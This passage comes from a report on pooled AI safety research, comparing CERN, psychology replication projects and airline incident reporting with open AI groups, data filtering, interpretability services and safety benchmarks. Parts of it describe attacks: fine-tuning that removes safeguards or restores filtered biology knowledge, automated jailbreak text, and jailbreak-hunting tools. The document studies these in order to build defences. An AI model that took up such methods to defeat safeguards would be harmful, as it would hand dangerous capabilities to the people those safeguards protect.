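Other proposals prioritise safety. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, considers an international "AI Safety Project" that would give many safety researchers computing power and access to advanced models. In the same year, Jason Hausenloy and colleagues proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI.

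| Proposal | What it would pool | Where people would work |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE | Computing, data, talent and research grants | Existing institutions across Europe |
| Centre for Future Generations | Money for large computing facilities, and research staff | A central hub and a network of programmes |
| Hoos and Irgens | Talent, infrastructure and long-term public funding | One European centre |
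| AI Safety Project | Safety researchers, computing and access to models | An international project |
| MAGIC | All development of the most advanced AI | One international body, with a ban elsewhere |

Supporters of a central laboratory dislike the distributed version. In *The RAISE trilemma*, Max Reddel, advanced AI director at the Centre for Future Generations, says the Commission must choose between helping academics obtain computing power, funding risky innovation and building a frontier laboratory. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of the name. A modest programme could still help researchers who only need enough computing power to study existing models.

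The comparison with CERN is weakest on why members stay. No company owns a collider that rivals the LHC, so physicists who need that kind of data have to work with CERN. Private firms own the largest AI computing clusters, and a researcher who leaves a public laboratory may find more computing power and higher pay at one of those firms. Computing power is also easier to divide than a detector. A country that left an AI consortium could spend its money on its own chips, but part of a detector is of little use for physics.

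AI equipment also loses its value faster. Wells gives four years as the typical useful life of the processors in a detector's data system. A detector project can keep them up to date at modest cost because they are a small part of the detector, but processors are the main equipment of an AI laboratory. The members would have to agree to pay for a large part of that equipment again every few years.

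The proposals also differ from CERN in purpose. CERN's 1953 founding convention excludes military work and requires the organisation to make its results generally available. The Centre for Future Generations lists security against external threats as a benefit of its plan, but a laboratory that worked on security probably couldn't publish everything. Of the proposals, the AI Safety Project has the least need to outspend companies, but it would depend on them for access to their models. Ho and colleagues also warned that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where the risks arise. MAGIC would recreate CERN's unique position by law, so governments would have to stop the firms that are now ahead.

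### Psychologists repeat 100 experiments

Most psychology experiments cost little to repeat, but researchers seldom repeat them. In 2011 Brian Nosek, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, began recruiting volunteers for the Reproducibility Project, in which they would share the work of repeating experiments. About 270 of them published the results in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) under the name Open Science Collaboration.

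The volunteers repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading journals. Each team chose a study that suited its skills and usually repeated the last experiment in the article. Teams asked the original researchers for their materials and comments on the plan, and registered the plan before collecting data. Coordinators used common procedures so that readers could compare the studies and check the analyses. Small laboratories could each contribute one experiment to a result that none could have produced alone.

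| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Original studies with a statistically significant result | 97% |
| Replications with a statistically significant result | 36% |
| Original effects within the replication's 95% confidence interval | 47% |
| Effects that the replicating teams judged they had reproduced | 39% |
| Effects still significant after combining both studies, assuming unbiased originals | 68% |

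On average, the replications found effects half as large as those in the original studies. The Open Science Collaboration also found that the strength of the original evidence predicted whether a study replicated better than the characteristics of the original and replication teams did. This is some evidence against the idea that most replications failed because the replicators were incompetent.

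### What the replication rate means

The 36% replication rate is consistent with very different shares of real effects, though many newspapers took it to mean that nearly two-thirds of psychology was false. The replications had an average power of 92%, meaning a 92% chance of a significant result if the effects were real and as large as originally reported. With effects half that size, the chance falls to about 39%, so every original effect could have been real but exaggerated and the replication rate would still have been close to 36%. The rate would also be about 36% if 37% of the effects were exactly as reported and the rest did not exist.

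When journals prefer significant results, published studies are likely to exaggerate effects. A small study of a weak effect reaches significance mainly when chance makes the effect look bigger than it is.

Daniel Gilbert, Gary King and colleagues raised a different objection in 2016, arguing that some replications had departed too far from the originals. One original study had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while its replication asked Americans to imagine those of a honeymoon. Replications whose plans the original researchers had endorsed succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 15% for the others. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that the data were consistent with a high rate of reproducibility. Members of the project replied that researchers may withhold their endorsement because they already doubt their own finding, and that neither optimism nor pessimism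 about reproducibility was yet justified.

A later project, *Many Labs 5* (2020), tested the objection. It took ten of the replications that had worried the original researchers, revised the methods after expert review, and ran both versions in several laboratories. The revisions made almost no difference. On a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship, the typical effect was 0.05 with the revised methods and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. This is good evidence that poor methods did not cause those ten failures, though the ten are not a random sample of the hundred. *Many Labs 2* (2018) repeated 28 other findings, each in dozens of laboratories, and reproduced about half. Findings that failed generally failed everywhere, so differences between populations explain little of the failure.

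These projects ended once they had published. The Psychological Science Accelerator, which Christopher Chartier started in 2017, is instead a standing network of hundreds of laboratories around the world. Members propose studies, a committee chooses among them, and laboratories volunteer to collect data. Its first study, with 11,570 participants in 41 countries, tested a well-known theory that people judge faces mainly by how trustworthy and how dominant they look.

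The theory held across all the world regions studied when the data were analysed with the original method, but in far fewer with another method that allowed the two kinds of judgement to be related. A distributed group can gather enough data to remove most doubts about chance and sampling, but its members can still disagree about what the data mean.

### How American airlines pool incident reports

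In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots but had no routine way of warning those at other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died.

Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report safety incidents confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes reports in a searchable database. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can penalize them, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations they report within ten days.

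Airlines also run reporting schemes under the FAA's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). A committee of airline, FAA and usually union representatives reviews each report. The program protects employees who report honest mistakes, but it doesn't cover crimes or deliberate disregard for safety.

The largest pool is Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which the FAA and the industry started in 2007 (FAA, 2021). It combines employees' reports with data from flight recorders and other sources. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the airlines' data and removes identifying details, so an airline can compare itself with the industry average without seeing a named competitor's record. *Peripheral Vision* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports that 45 airlines belonged by August 2015, and that low cost and tight security helped attract operators of business jets.

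Outsiders cannot search ASIAS, because pilots who feared dismissal and airlines that feared bad publicity or lawsuits would report less. The public therefore has to rely on official auditors to find out whether the system works.

### Whether pooled reports have prevented accidents

Auditors have mostly complained that the FAA collects data faster than it uses them. In 2009 the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had no way of compiling ASAP reports to identify national trends. It also found inconsistent use and potential abuse of the programme. One committee that handled a report on a fatal accident included an FAA inspector who had previously flown for the airline and later shared confidential information with it. Claims Journal's *Federal Air Safety Program Falling Short* (2012) describes similar findings about a scheme for air traffic controllers,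 which gathered many reports but did not use them effectively.

ASIAS received a more favourable but still mixed review. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) found that the system lacked advanced capabilities and that the FAA's own safety inspectors had limited access to it. These audits examined how the FAA ran its programmes and did not estimate how many accidents the programmes had prevented.

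The FAA says that the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint government and industry group, helped cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 83% between 1998 and 2008. ASIAS started only in 2007, so it can explain little of that fall. Older reporting schemes and better terrain-warning equipment, engines and training may all have contributed, and airlines adopted many of these at the same time.

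Fatal accidents are also too rare for a clear test. Suppose airlines averaged one a year and a new programme halved the rate. Researchers would need about 45 years of records from before the change and another 45 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if nothing else changed. Near misses are more common, so researchers could detect a change sooner, but a successful reporting scheme can make near misses appear to rise by encouraging people to report them.

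Safety data are not enough if nobody acts on them. In January 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of 15,214 occasions in a little over three years when an airliner and a helicopter had come close to each other there. The head of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the collision, criticised the FAA for failing to act on that information.

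The best-supported claim for these schemes is therefore that they reveal hazards a single airline would miss. It is reasonable to think this has saved lives, but nobody has established how many.

### What transfers to AI

Psychology's method is probably the easiest to copy. A group of laboratories could select 100 published findings about AI safety, register their plans in advance and repeat the experiments on open-weight models. If 36 succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the field's replication rate would be about 27% to 45%, assuming a random sample. The organisers should agree beforehand on what counts as success, since psychologists' estimates of their replication rate ranged from 36% to 68% depending on the measure. Findings that need the largest models would be expensive to repeat, and findings about closed models might be impossible to repeat.

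Slowness is a greater problem for AI research than for the other fields. Funders divided up the work on ATLAS in 1998, and the detector recorded its first collisions in 2009. The Reproducibility Project took about four years. A consortium that took as long to study one AI model would probably report on a system that few people still used. It could instead test whether a method, such as a way of detecting hidden goals, still works on each new generation of models.

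Physicists and psychologists can publish almost everything because their results give an attacker little help. Airlines keep their data confidential mostly to protect the people and companies involved, so once an analyst removes the names, everyone can use the lessons safely. A description of how to make an AI model help with a weapon is dangerous even without names, so AI firms that share incidents would also have to limit who receives the technical details. An internal review like the one at ATLAS could help decide who should receive them, though its reviewers would need to look for hazards as well as errors.

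Airlines compete on fares and routes but share an interest in avoiding crashes, because a crash at one frightens passengers away from all of them. AI firms also lose if an accident damages the public's trust. But they may be reluctant to share information, because an incident report may reveal what an unreleased model can do and a better safety method may be a selling point. Immunity may also appeal less to AI firms. Pilots value it because the FAA can suspend their licences, whereas a firm that faces no penalty for an incident gains little from a promise not to punish it.

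AI also lacks an agreed measure of safety. Physicists have a common threshold for claiming a discovery, and aviation regulators can divide fatal accidents by the number of flights. AI developers haven't agreed on what counts as an incident, or on whether to divide the total by users, conversations, hours of unsupervised work or something else. A firm with 50 reported incidents may be more dangerous than one with five, or it may have more customers and search harder for faults. Members of an AI consortium could start by recording how long each reported fault takes to fix and whether it comes back in the next model.

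## Case studies of open groups that build AI models and research tools

Physicists and airlines already had budgets when they began to pool resources. The volunteers who set out in 2020 to build open language models had skills and spare time but almost no computing power, so they had to get it from companies, governments and charities. The source of that computing power affected who joined, who made the decisions and how long the work lasted.

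### EleutherAI's volunteers

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an attempt to make a public copy of GPT-3, a language model that people could use only through OpenAI's service. Most of its early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields, according to Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) in *EleutherAI*. They worked on Discord, a chat service, where anybody could read nearly all the discussion and offer to help. A member with an idea usually tried it alone first, then recruited others and asked for a share of the group's computing power.

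The donors of that computing power included CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips; Stability AI, which develops image generators; and Google's TPU Research Cloud. The volunteers used it to train GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest English-language model that anyone could download when it came out in 2022. They also built the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text, and a program that runs standard tests on language models. Other laboratories soon adopted both.

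Phang and colleagues report that newcomers to EleutherAI learned quickly by watching research in progress, and that people in this informal setting were more willing to share half-finished ideas and negative results. But all five writers belonged to the group, and their evidence is anecdotal. For example, they repeat Raymond's claim that bugs are easy to find when enough people look, but don't count the errors that outsiders found.

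Phang and colleagues acknowledge that some volunteers lost interest and delivered their work late or not at all. Other laboratories with more computing power could take an idea from the public channels and publish it first without giving credit, but Phang and colleagues decided this risk was worth taking. The group thought carefully before releasing a model, but nobody could check every conversation for dangerous information, so it relied on members' judgement.

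In 2023 EleutherAI set up a non-profit institute that could employ people, which made it less dependent on volunteers' enthusiasm. Its members had discussed AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, since the group began. But before the institute, they had helped safety research mainly by giving other people models and tools.

### What Pythia's checkpoints let researchers test

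*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models that EleutherAI designed with many intermediate checkpoints, to help researchers find out when a behaviour appears during training. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed, for a total of 16 models.

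The Pythia team saved 154 checkpoints of each model: one before training, ten during the first 512 steps, and then one every 1,000 steps. Models trained on the same version of the Pile were given the same text in the same order. A published tool reconstructs the exact text used at each step.

Suppose a model does not flatter users at step 64,000 but does at step 65,000. Between those checkpoints, it was trained on about 2.1 billion tokens, or 0.7% of its training text, and a researcher can search them for a likely cause. The researcher can then restart training at step 64,000 without the suspect documents. If the flattery appears anyway, those documents were not necessary for it. Because models of every size were trained on the same text, the researcher can also check whether larger models start flattering users earlier.

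To study gender bias, Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% or 21% of a model's training after changing most masculine pronouns in the text to feminine ones. The resulting models showed less bias on a targeted test. They also found that a passage's position in the training data didn't affect whether a model memorised it, so a developer probably can't protect private information just by moving it earlier or later in training.

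They also found that about 45% of the way through training, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions whose key terms appeared often in the training text. Smaller models showed little of this pattern, so a laboratory that could afford to study only small models would have missed it.

Pythia covers only English. It has one training run for each model size and version of the training text, so a difference between two models could be due to chance. The models also lack the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, so researchers who want to study that stage have to add it themselves.

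### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model

A few hundred steps of fine-tuning are often enough to undo safeguards that a developer added after training. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), EleutherAI and AISI tested whether a model trained without dangerous material would be harder to make unsafe.

To avoid working with real weapons information, they used a stand-in called WMDP-Bio. It is a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapons maker would need to know. They then built a filter to remove text on these subjects from the training data:

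1. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the subjects.
2. A simple program searched every training document for those terms and kept any document with fewer than two. More than 90% passed at this stage.
3. A small classifier read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

The whole process used less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, or 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version applied the same rule in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed about 5% of documents.

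O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. They used Pythia's design and trained every model on 550 billion tokens. This made the comparison much cleaner than one between models from different companies, which differ in many other ways.

On the standard version of the test, always picking the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, they scored each possible answer separately so that the model could not compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not noticeably fall.

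O'Brien and colleagues mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model so that dangerous subjects scramble its internal activity. The two methods did about equally well against ordinary questions, but filtering was much better at withstanding changes to the weights. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology over 10,000 steps, the filtered models were still substantially resistant. The researchers describe this as an improvement of more than ten times over methods applied after training.

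Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the biology. Honest users would therefore be less likely to undo the filtering by accident.

### How much protection the filter gives

The attack took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 at a hypothetical price of $3 per chip-hour. An attacker who can afford 10,000 steps can probably afford many more. O'Brien and colleagues accept this but suggest that good training text would be harder to get than computing time, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But that sum also paid for the test questions, so an attacker who needed only the documents might spend far less.

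The filter also did not stop a model from using information that a user supplied. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held up against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage may not need a model to read it. This is a fair reply for a single fact, but less so for a task that requires piecing together many documents.

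The researchers suspect that filtering training data works for precise scientific knowledge because only a small share of documents contain it. A tendency such as rudeness requires no precise knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost any text. They also trained models on false biology, hoping that false information would be harder to correct than missing information. This gave no convincing improvement and sometimes raised the models' scores. They published this failure along with their other results.

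In their later review, Casper and colleagues add that the filter removed many harmless documents. They don't know whether larger models, which learn more from fewer examples, would need stricter filtering. They also cite a test in which a form of filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Casper and O'Brien worked on both papers, so the review is not an independent check on the experiment, though they had no obvious reason to include results that count against their own work.

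Researchers cannot easily explain why filtering worked in one case and not the other, because companies rarely disclose how much text they removed or how they chose it. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models, so others can investigate at least one of the two cases, but they withheld a dataset of filtered text as a precaution.

Open groups tend to rely on donated and public computing, and the experiment needed both. CoreWeave donated the chips used to develop the filter, and the tampering tests ran on Isambard, a British public computing cluster. AISI also contributed specialists in attacking models, whom a volunteer group might have struggled to recruit.

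### BigScience and its borrowed supercomputer

The founders of the BigScience workshop had a computer in mind before they looked for people. In late 2020 and early 2021, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face talked with the managers of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer with nearly 2,700 AI chips, about what researchers could do with it. They settled on a very large multilingual language model. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) describes how a grant of computing time turned this plan into an international project.

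The number of working groups grew from the 10 proposed to 30. Some designed and trained the model, while others collected text, wrote tests or studied legal and ethical questions. Each group had chairs who met every two weeks. The organisers approached universities, national libraries and campaign groups outside their own networks early enough for newcomers to influence the goals.

More than 1,200 people registered, a figure that *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the finished model, also gives. But Akiki and colleagues could trace only 365 people, or about 30%, who had contributed directly to the published work. The 308 whose location they knew lived in 38 countries. Some of the other registrants may have helped in discussions that left no record, but 365 is a better estimate than 1,200 of how many people did the work.

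The project produced ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte collection of text, and BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters released in July 2022. BLOOM's licence lets people download and adapt the model but forbids certain harmful uses. The licence was an attempt to combine openness with responsibility, although it restrains only people who fear legal action or want to follow the rules.

Whether BigScience produced much safety research depends on what counts as safety research. Participants tested whether the model treated different groups unfairly, measured its carbon footprint and worked out rules for handling other people's data. Phang and colleagues complained that the project paid little attention to technical alignment or the risk of human extinction. They were comparing it with their own organisation, but their complaint is consistent with Akiki and colleagues' list of working groups.

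Akiki and colleagues acknowledge that far fewer people could have trained a multilingual model. Biderman and colleagues, a team of 13, found that Pythia did about as well as BLOOM models on common English tests. The extra people at BigScience, which built BLOOM, mainly helped to choose languages and sources and to set the rules, and those tests don't measure how good these choices were.

### Decisions and credit without an employer

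BigScience tried to decide by consensus, addressing the concerns of everyone a decision affected before going ahead. Its fixed period on the supercomputer made this hard. Ideally, the participants would have agreed on how to govern the data before collecting any, then analysed the data and revised the rules. The supercomputer's schedule forced them to do much of this at the same time.

The project depended on Hugging Face for urgent decisions, although it appeared to have no leader. When a deadline approached and a question was still unsettled, the company often assigned its own staff to it. Two of its employees also managed the project, one of them full-time. Akiki and colleagues, several of whom worked for the company, doubt that the project would have achieved as much without this help.

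The organisers never created a legal entity. This let employees of other companies join without a long approval process, although some firms' lawyers were wary of a project that did not legally exist. Without a legal entity, the project also could not pay contributors or buy data licences. Most people contributed to gain experience, contacts or co-authorship of a paper, or because they believed in the goal. People who needed a wage could not easily give the project much time, which probably narrowed the range of participants.

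Only 24 people, 2% of those who registered, answered a survey at the end of the project. They rated communication within working groups highly and communication between groups much lower, and several wanted more direction and more money. Almost 70% said they would join a similar project, and none said they would not, but people who had given up on the project were probably the least likely to reply.

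The organised work ended with a final workshop in May 2022. Some participants went on to BigCode, which builds open models for programming, and BigLAM, which works with libraries, archives and museums. Others joined a European-funded consortium on speech and text. The network continued after the grant ended, but BigScience had no permanent staff to repair BLOOM if someone found a fault. A consortium that expects people to rely on its model should budget for repairs before training begins.

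### Ai2's models and safety tools

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) avoids some of these problems because it has employees and long-term funding. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set it up in Seattle in 2014 as a non-profit. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation announced $75 million and Nvidia $77 million for a project led by Ai2 to build open models for scientists.

Ai2's main language models, called OLMo, are fully open and come with checkpoints, so researchers can trace a behaviour through training as they can with Pythia, but in more capable models. Ai2's *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024) also lists several tools for making other people's models safer:

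| Tool | What it provides |
|---|---|
| WildTeaming | A method for finding and reproducing tricks that people have used to get round safeguards |
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 examples for training models to resist such tricks |
| WildGuard | A small model that checks whether a request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the model refused |
| PolygloToxicityPrompts | 425,000 prompts in 17 languages for testing whether a model produces toxic text |

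WildGuard is small enough to run as a filter alongside an open model, and developers can inspect the 92,000 labelled examples behind it. Ai2 reports that WildTeaming found up to 4.5 times as many distinct successful attacks as earlier systems. Attackers can also use WildTeaming, but it starts from tricks that people had already invented, so it probably adds less risk than a catalogue of new ones would.

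Ai2 argues that fixes to closed models are stopgaps, because companies patch one narrow behaviour at a time and don't document how they use outsiders' findings. It doesn't compare how long fixes last in open and closed models, so this is still an opinion, and one that suits an organisation built around openness. As well as working openly, Ai2 has a safety committee and a review board examine its research, whereas EleutherAI's early members relied mostly on informal norms.

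### Remote access to the inside of large models

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University in Boston, loads large open-weight models once and lets many researchers experiment on them over the internet. A researcher can download such a model but may be unable to run it. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory for its weights alone, which takes at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

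*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how the two work together. A researcher wants to know what happens if three of a model's artificial neurons become very active while it completes the phrase "The truth is the". The researcher writes a few lines of code on a laptop, and a software library called NNsight turns them into a list of instructions and sends it to NDIF's server. The server runs the model, changes the three neurons at the right moment and returns the result. With this change, the model completes the phrase with "lie" instead of "truth".

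The change applies only to that request, so other people can use the same copy of the model at the same time. On an ordinary supercomputer, each researcher would have to load a separate copy, which takes longer for larger models. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, the shared service was faster for models with three billion parameters or more.

They also surveyed 184 papers about the internals of language models to see whether researchers needed this help. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%. Much better open-weight models were available for part of that time. Some researchers may have preferred small models because they are easier to understand, so a lack of computing power is probably not the only reason they studied weaker models.

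The National Science Foundation supports NDIF with an award of $9 million, and the service runs mainly on DeltaAI, a public supercomputer in Illinois. Researchers need permission from a model's developer to use it, which they normally get through Hugging Face. NDIF has no closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could install the same system and let outsiders study a model's internals without handing over the weights, which would be a form of structured access. A company would still have to trust that users couldn't work out too much from the results.

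### A computing cluster reserved for safety research

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, lends computing power directly to researchers. Its *Compute Cluster* describes 256 A100 chips that they can use free of charge, with help from staff. If the chips ran all year, they would provide about 2.2 million chip-hours, worth roughly $4.5 million at a hypothetical $2 per chip-hour.

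Researchers have used the cluster for dozens of papers. One team found a way to automatically generate text that gets past the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. Another built a lie detector that asks a model unrelated questions after a suspected lie. A third showed that a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning could make Meta's Llama 2 refuse fewer than 1% of harmful requests. Critics of open weights have used findings like this, so research on a shared cluster can also support the case against openness.

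A list of papers can't show how many depended on the cluster, since professors at Berkeley or Stanford might have found chips elsewhere. The case for the cluster is stronger for researchers at poorer universities. But by September 2025 CAIS was accepting new outside applications only from people who already had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. This spares CAIS from judging every application, but a researcher whom Schmidt Sciences turns down can miss out on the computing as well as the money.

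### What each arrangement costs the people in it

| Group | Source of computing | Who does the work | Who decides | Who gets the credit | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI in its early years | Donations, mostly from companies | Volunteers | Whoever starts a project | Contributors, unless outsiders publish first | Became a non-profit with staff |
| BigScience | French public supercomputer | Mostly unpaid participants, with help from Hugging Face | Working groups, by consensus | Authors of at least 16 papers, as well as the model's contributors | Ended in 2022, with several successors |
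| Ai2 | Its own funds, public money and Nvidia | Employees | The institute | Mainly its researchers | Still releasing models |
| NDIF | American public supercomputer | University staff build it, outside researchers use it | Users choose their experiments, model developers control permission | Users publish their own papers | Depends on continued public funding |
| CAIS cluster | Its own cluster | Outside researchers, with CAIS support staff | CAIS, and a partner charity for new users | Users publish their own papers | Narrowed access for new users |

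Groups with paid staff have found it easier to continue. Volunteers worked best where they could leave without doing much damage. An EleutherAI member who lost interest delayed one project among many. At BigScience, by contrast, a delay in collecting text could hold up the training, and the supercomputer's managers would not wait indefinitely.

NDIF and the CAIS cluster avoid most disputes over credit and goals because their users only have to agree on how to share the machines. But the users also don't combine their work into something larger. Building BLOOM and running the *Deep Ignorance* comparison each required concentrating computing time on one project instead of splitting it among many separate ones.

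All of these groups depend on the generosity or policies of others. Physicists supply parts of a detector because they need the finished machine, but a chip company can stop donating without losing anything it needs. EleutherAI reduced this risk by having several donors. Companies such as CoreWeave and Nvidia also have a commercial reason to keep helping, because they benefit when more people train models, but they won't necessarily support the safety research that matters most.

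### How far these models are from the frontier

As a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. By this rule, each *Deep Ignorance* model took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens and released in 2024, took about 1,600 times as many. At 40% of its top speed, the CAIS cluster could train a *Deep Ignorance* model in about eight days but would need 36 years to train Llama 3.1 405B. The best models have since far surpassed Llama 3.1 405B.

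None of these groups has trained a model comparable to those that broke into Hugging Face, though Ai2 has come closer than the volunteer groups. The largest model in its Olmo 3 family, from November 2025, has 32 billion parameters, which is enough to study how a model learns to reason through a problem or to refuse a request. But the groups can't use their own models to study how behaviour like the break-in develops during training.

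Researchers can do some safety research with open-weight models from companies. Through a service like NDIF, they could look for signs of deception inside a model far more capable than Pythia. But they couldn't trace any deception they found to its source without the training data and earlier checkpoints. The hardest questions for them to study are therefore those that need both a highly capable model and control over its training.

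An open group could test filtering, for example, by training pairs of filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes to see whether the protection weakens as the models grow, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend. Steady protection from one billion to 30 billion parameters would be encouraging, but a much larger model might still infer the missing facts from harmless text. Only a frontier developer could check this directly. Without releasing any weights, it could train a filtered and an unfiltered version and let outside testers try to restore the missing knowledge.

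## Case studies of consortia for AI safety testing and incident sharing

Before outsiders can test a frontier company's models, someone has to write the tests and decide who sees the results. Developers also need to hear about each other's failures in time to avoid repeating them. Several groups now do this work, through arrangements that range from a public benchmark to private exchanges between rivals.

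### AILuminate and its secret questions

MLCommons is a non-profit consortium of technology companies and universities, funded largely by fees from its company members. It is best known for MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware and software. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a benchmark that measures how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. Working groups with members from companies, universities and civil society chose 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, hate and breaches of privacy, and defined what counts as a harmful answer for each. Outside suppliers then wrote more than 24,000 questions and requests.

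Half of the MLCommons test questions are for practice, and MLCommons has published 1,200 of those. It keeps the other half, 12,000 questions, secret for official tests, in which several language models judge the answers. A chatbot earns the top grade, "excellent", if fewer than 0.1% of its answers break the rules. The lower grades compare it with a reference based on openly available models. A "good" chatbot gives between half and one and a half times as many harmful answers as the reference, and a "poor" one gives more than three times as many.

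In the first results, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's open-weight Gemma 2 9B were graded "very good", while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B were graded "good". Ai2's fully open OLMo was graded "poor", although MLCommons pointed out that it was a research model not designed with safety in mind. OLMo did worst, but Gemma, a small open-weight model, beat GPT-4o, which suggests that a developer's safety training affects these grades more than its release policy does.

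MLCommons keeps the official questions secret because a developer who had them could train a model to refuse those exact requests. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 3% of dangerous requests, and its developer trains it on the official questions until it fails only 0.3% of them. Users who word their requests differently may still get harmful answers 3% of the time. Secrecy also lets MLCommons compare a model's results on the practice and official questions, and a large gap would suggest that the developer had trained on the practice questions.

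However, outsiders can't check the official questions for mistakes, and some of the companies that MLCommons grades are also its members. The judging models can also misgrade answers. If they wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless answers, a chatbot that gave only harmless answers would be marked down for 60 violations in 12,000 answers, five times the limit for "excellent".

The original test also sends only one message at a time and doesn't try to trick the chatbot. In October 2025 MLCommons tried out a separate test that uses tricks to get round safeguards, and reported that text models' safety scores fell by about 20 percentage points on average. It is hard to tell whether either test has made products safer, because developers were already working on their safeguards and would probably have improved them anyway.

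### The AI Alliance

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance with more than 50 organisations in December 2023 to promote open innovation in AI. Safety is one of several aims. In its FAQ, the AI Alliance says members plan to build benchmarks and a catalogue of vetted safety tools, support open models, encourage new AI chips, teach AI skills and inform policymakers.

Applicants have to share the alliance's values, commit to significant projects, add to its diversity and have a reputation among people who build, teach or promote AI. None of these criteria is financial. The alliance also offers "flexible levels of collaboration", which makes it easy to join but hard to judge whether a member has contributed enough.

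The alliance's FAQ lists well-known products that members had created, including MLPerf, Llama 2 and BLOOM. All of them predate the alliance, so they are evidence of who joined rather than of what it achieved. A safety tool that members built together and that outside developers then adopted would be better evidence of its achievements.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face breach became public. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* reports that nearly 40 companies joined at launch, including Microsoft, Cisco, Adobe and SAP. The members planned to build open tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities in AI products and for controlling AI agents, systems that use a language model to take actions on a computer.

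On launch day, Nvidia publicly released a tool called NOOA, which the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) describes as a framework that makes agents easier to test, trace and audit. The tool may be useful, but it can't be a result of the members' cooperation, because Nvidia had it ready on the first day.

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were still not members of the alliance in October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), although OpenAI and Google had signed the July letter defending open-weight models. When asked why OpenAI had not joined, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, replied that hundreds of companies were waiting for approval, but did not say whether OpenAI was one of them.

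Some security specialists were doubtful from the start. Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, told Infosecurity Magazine that the leading developers needed to take part and that the industry needed rules on liability when an agent exceeds its instructions. Gene Moody of Action1 doubted the alliance would have enough impact, because people who run models themselves can remove the controls. Its tools could still help companies that want to control their own agents.

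Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages open-source projects, on 2 September, The Stack reports in *nvidia moves open security alliance to linux foundation*. Members can contribute tools, models or research, and help write guidance for regulators. In *Building AI security in the open* (2026), the software company GitLab says it joined because AI security improves when many defenders can inspect and test it, and describes its membership as an extension of work it was already doing in public.

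### A confidential exchange for incidents

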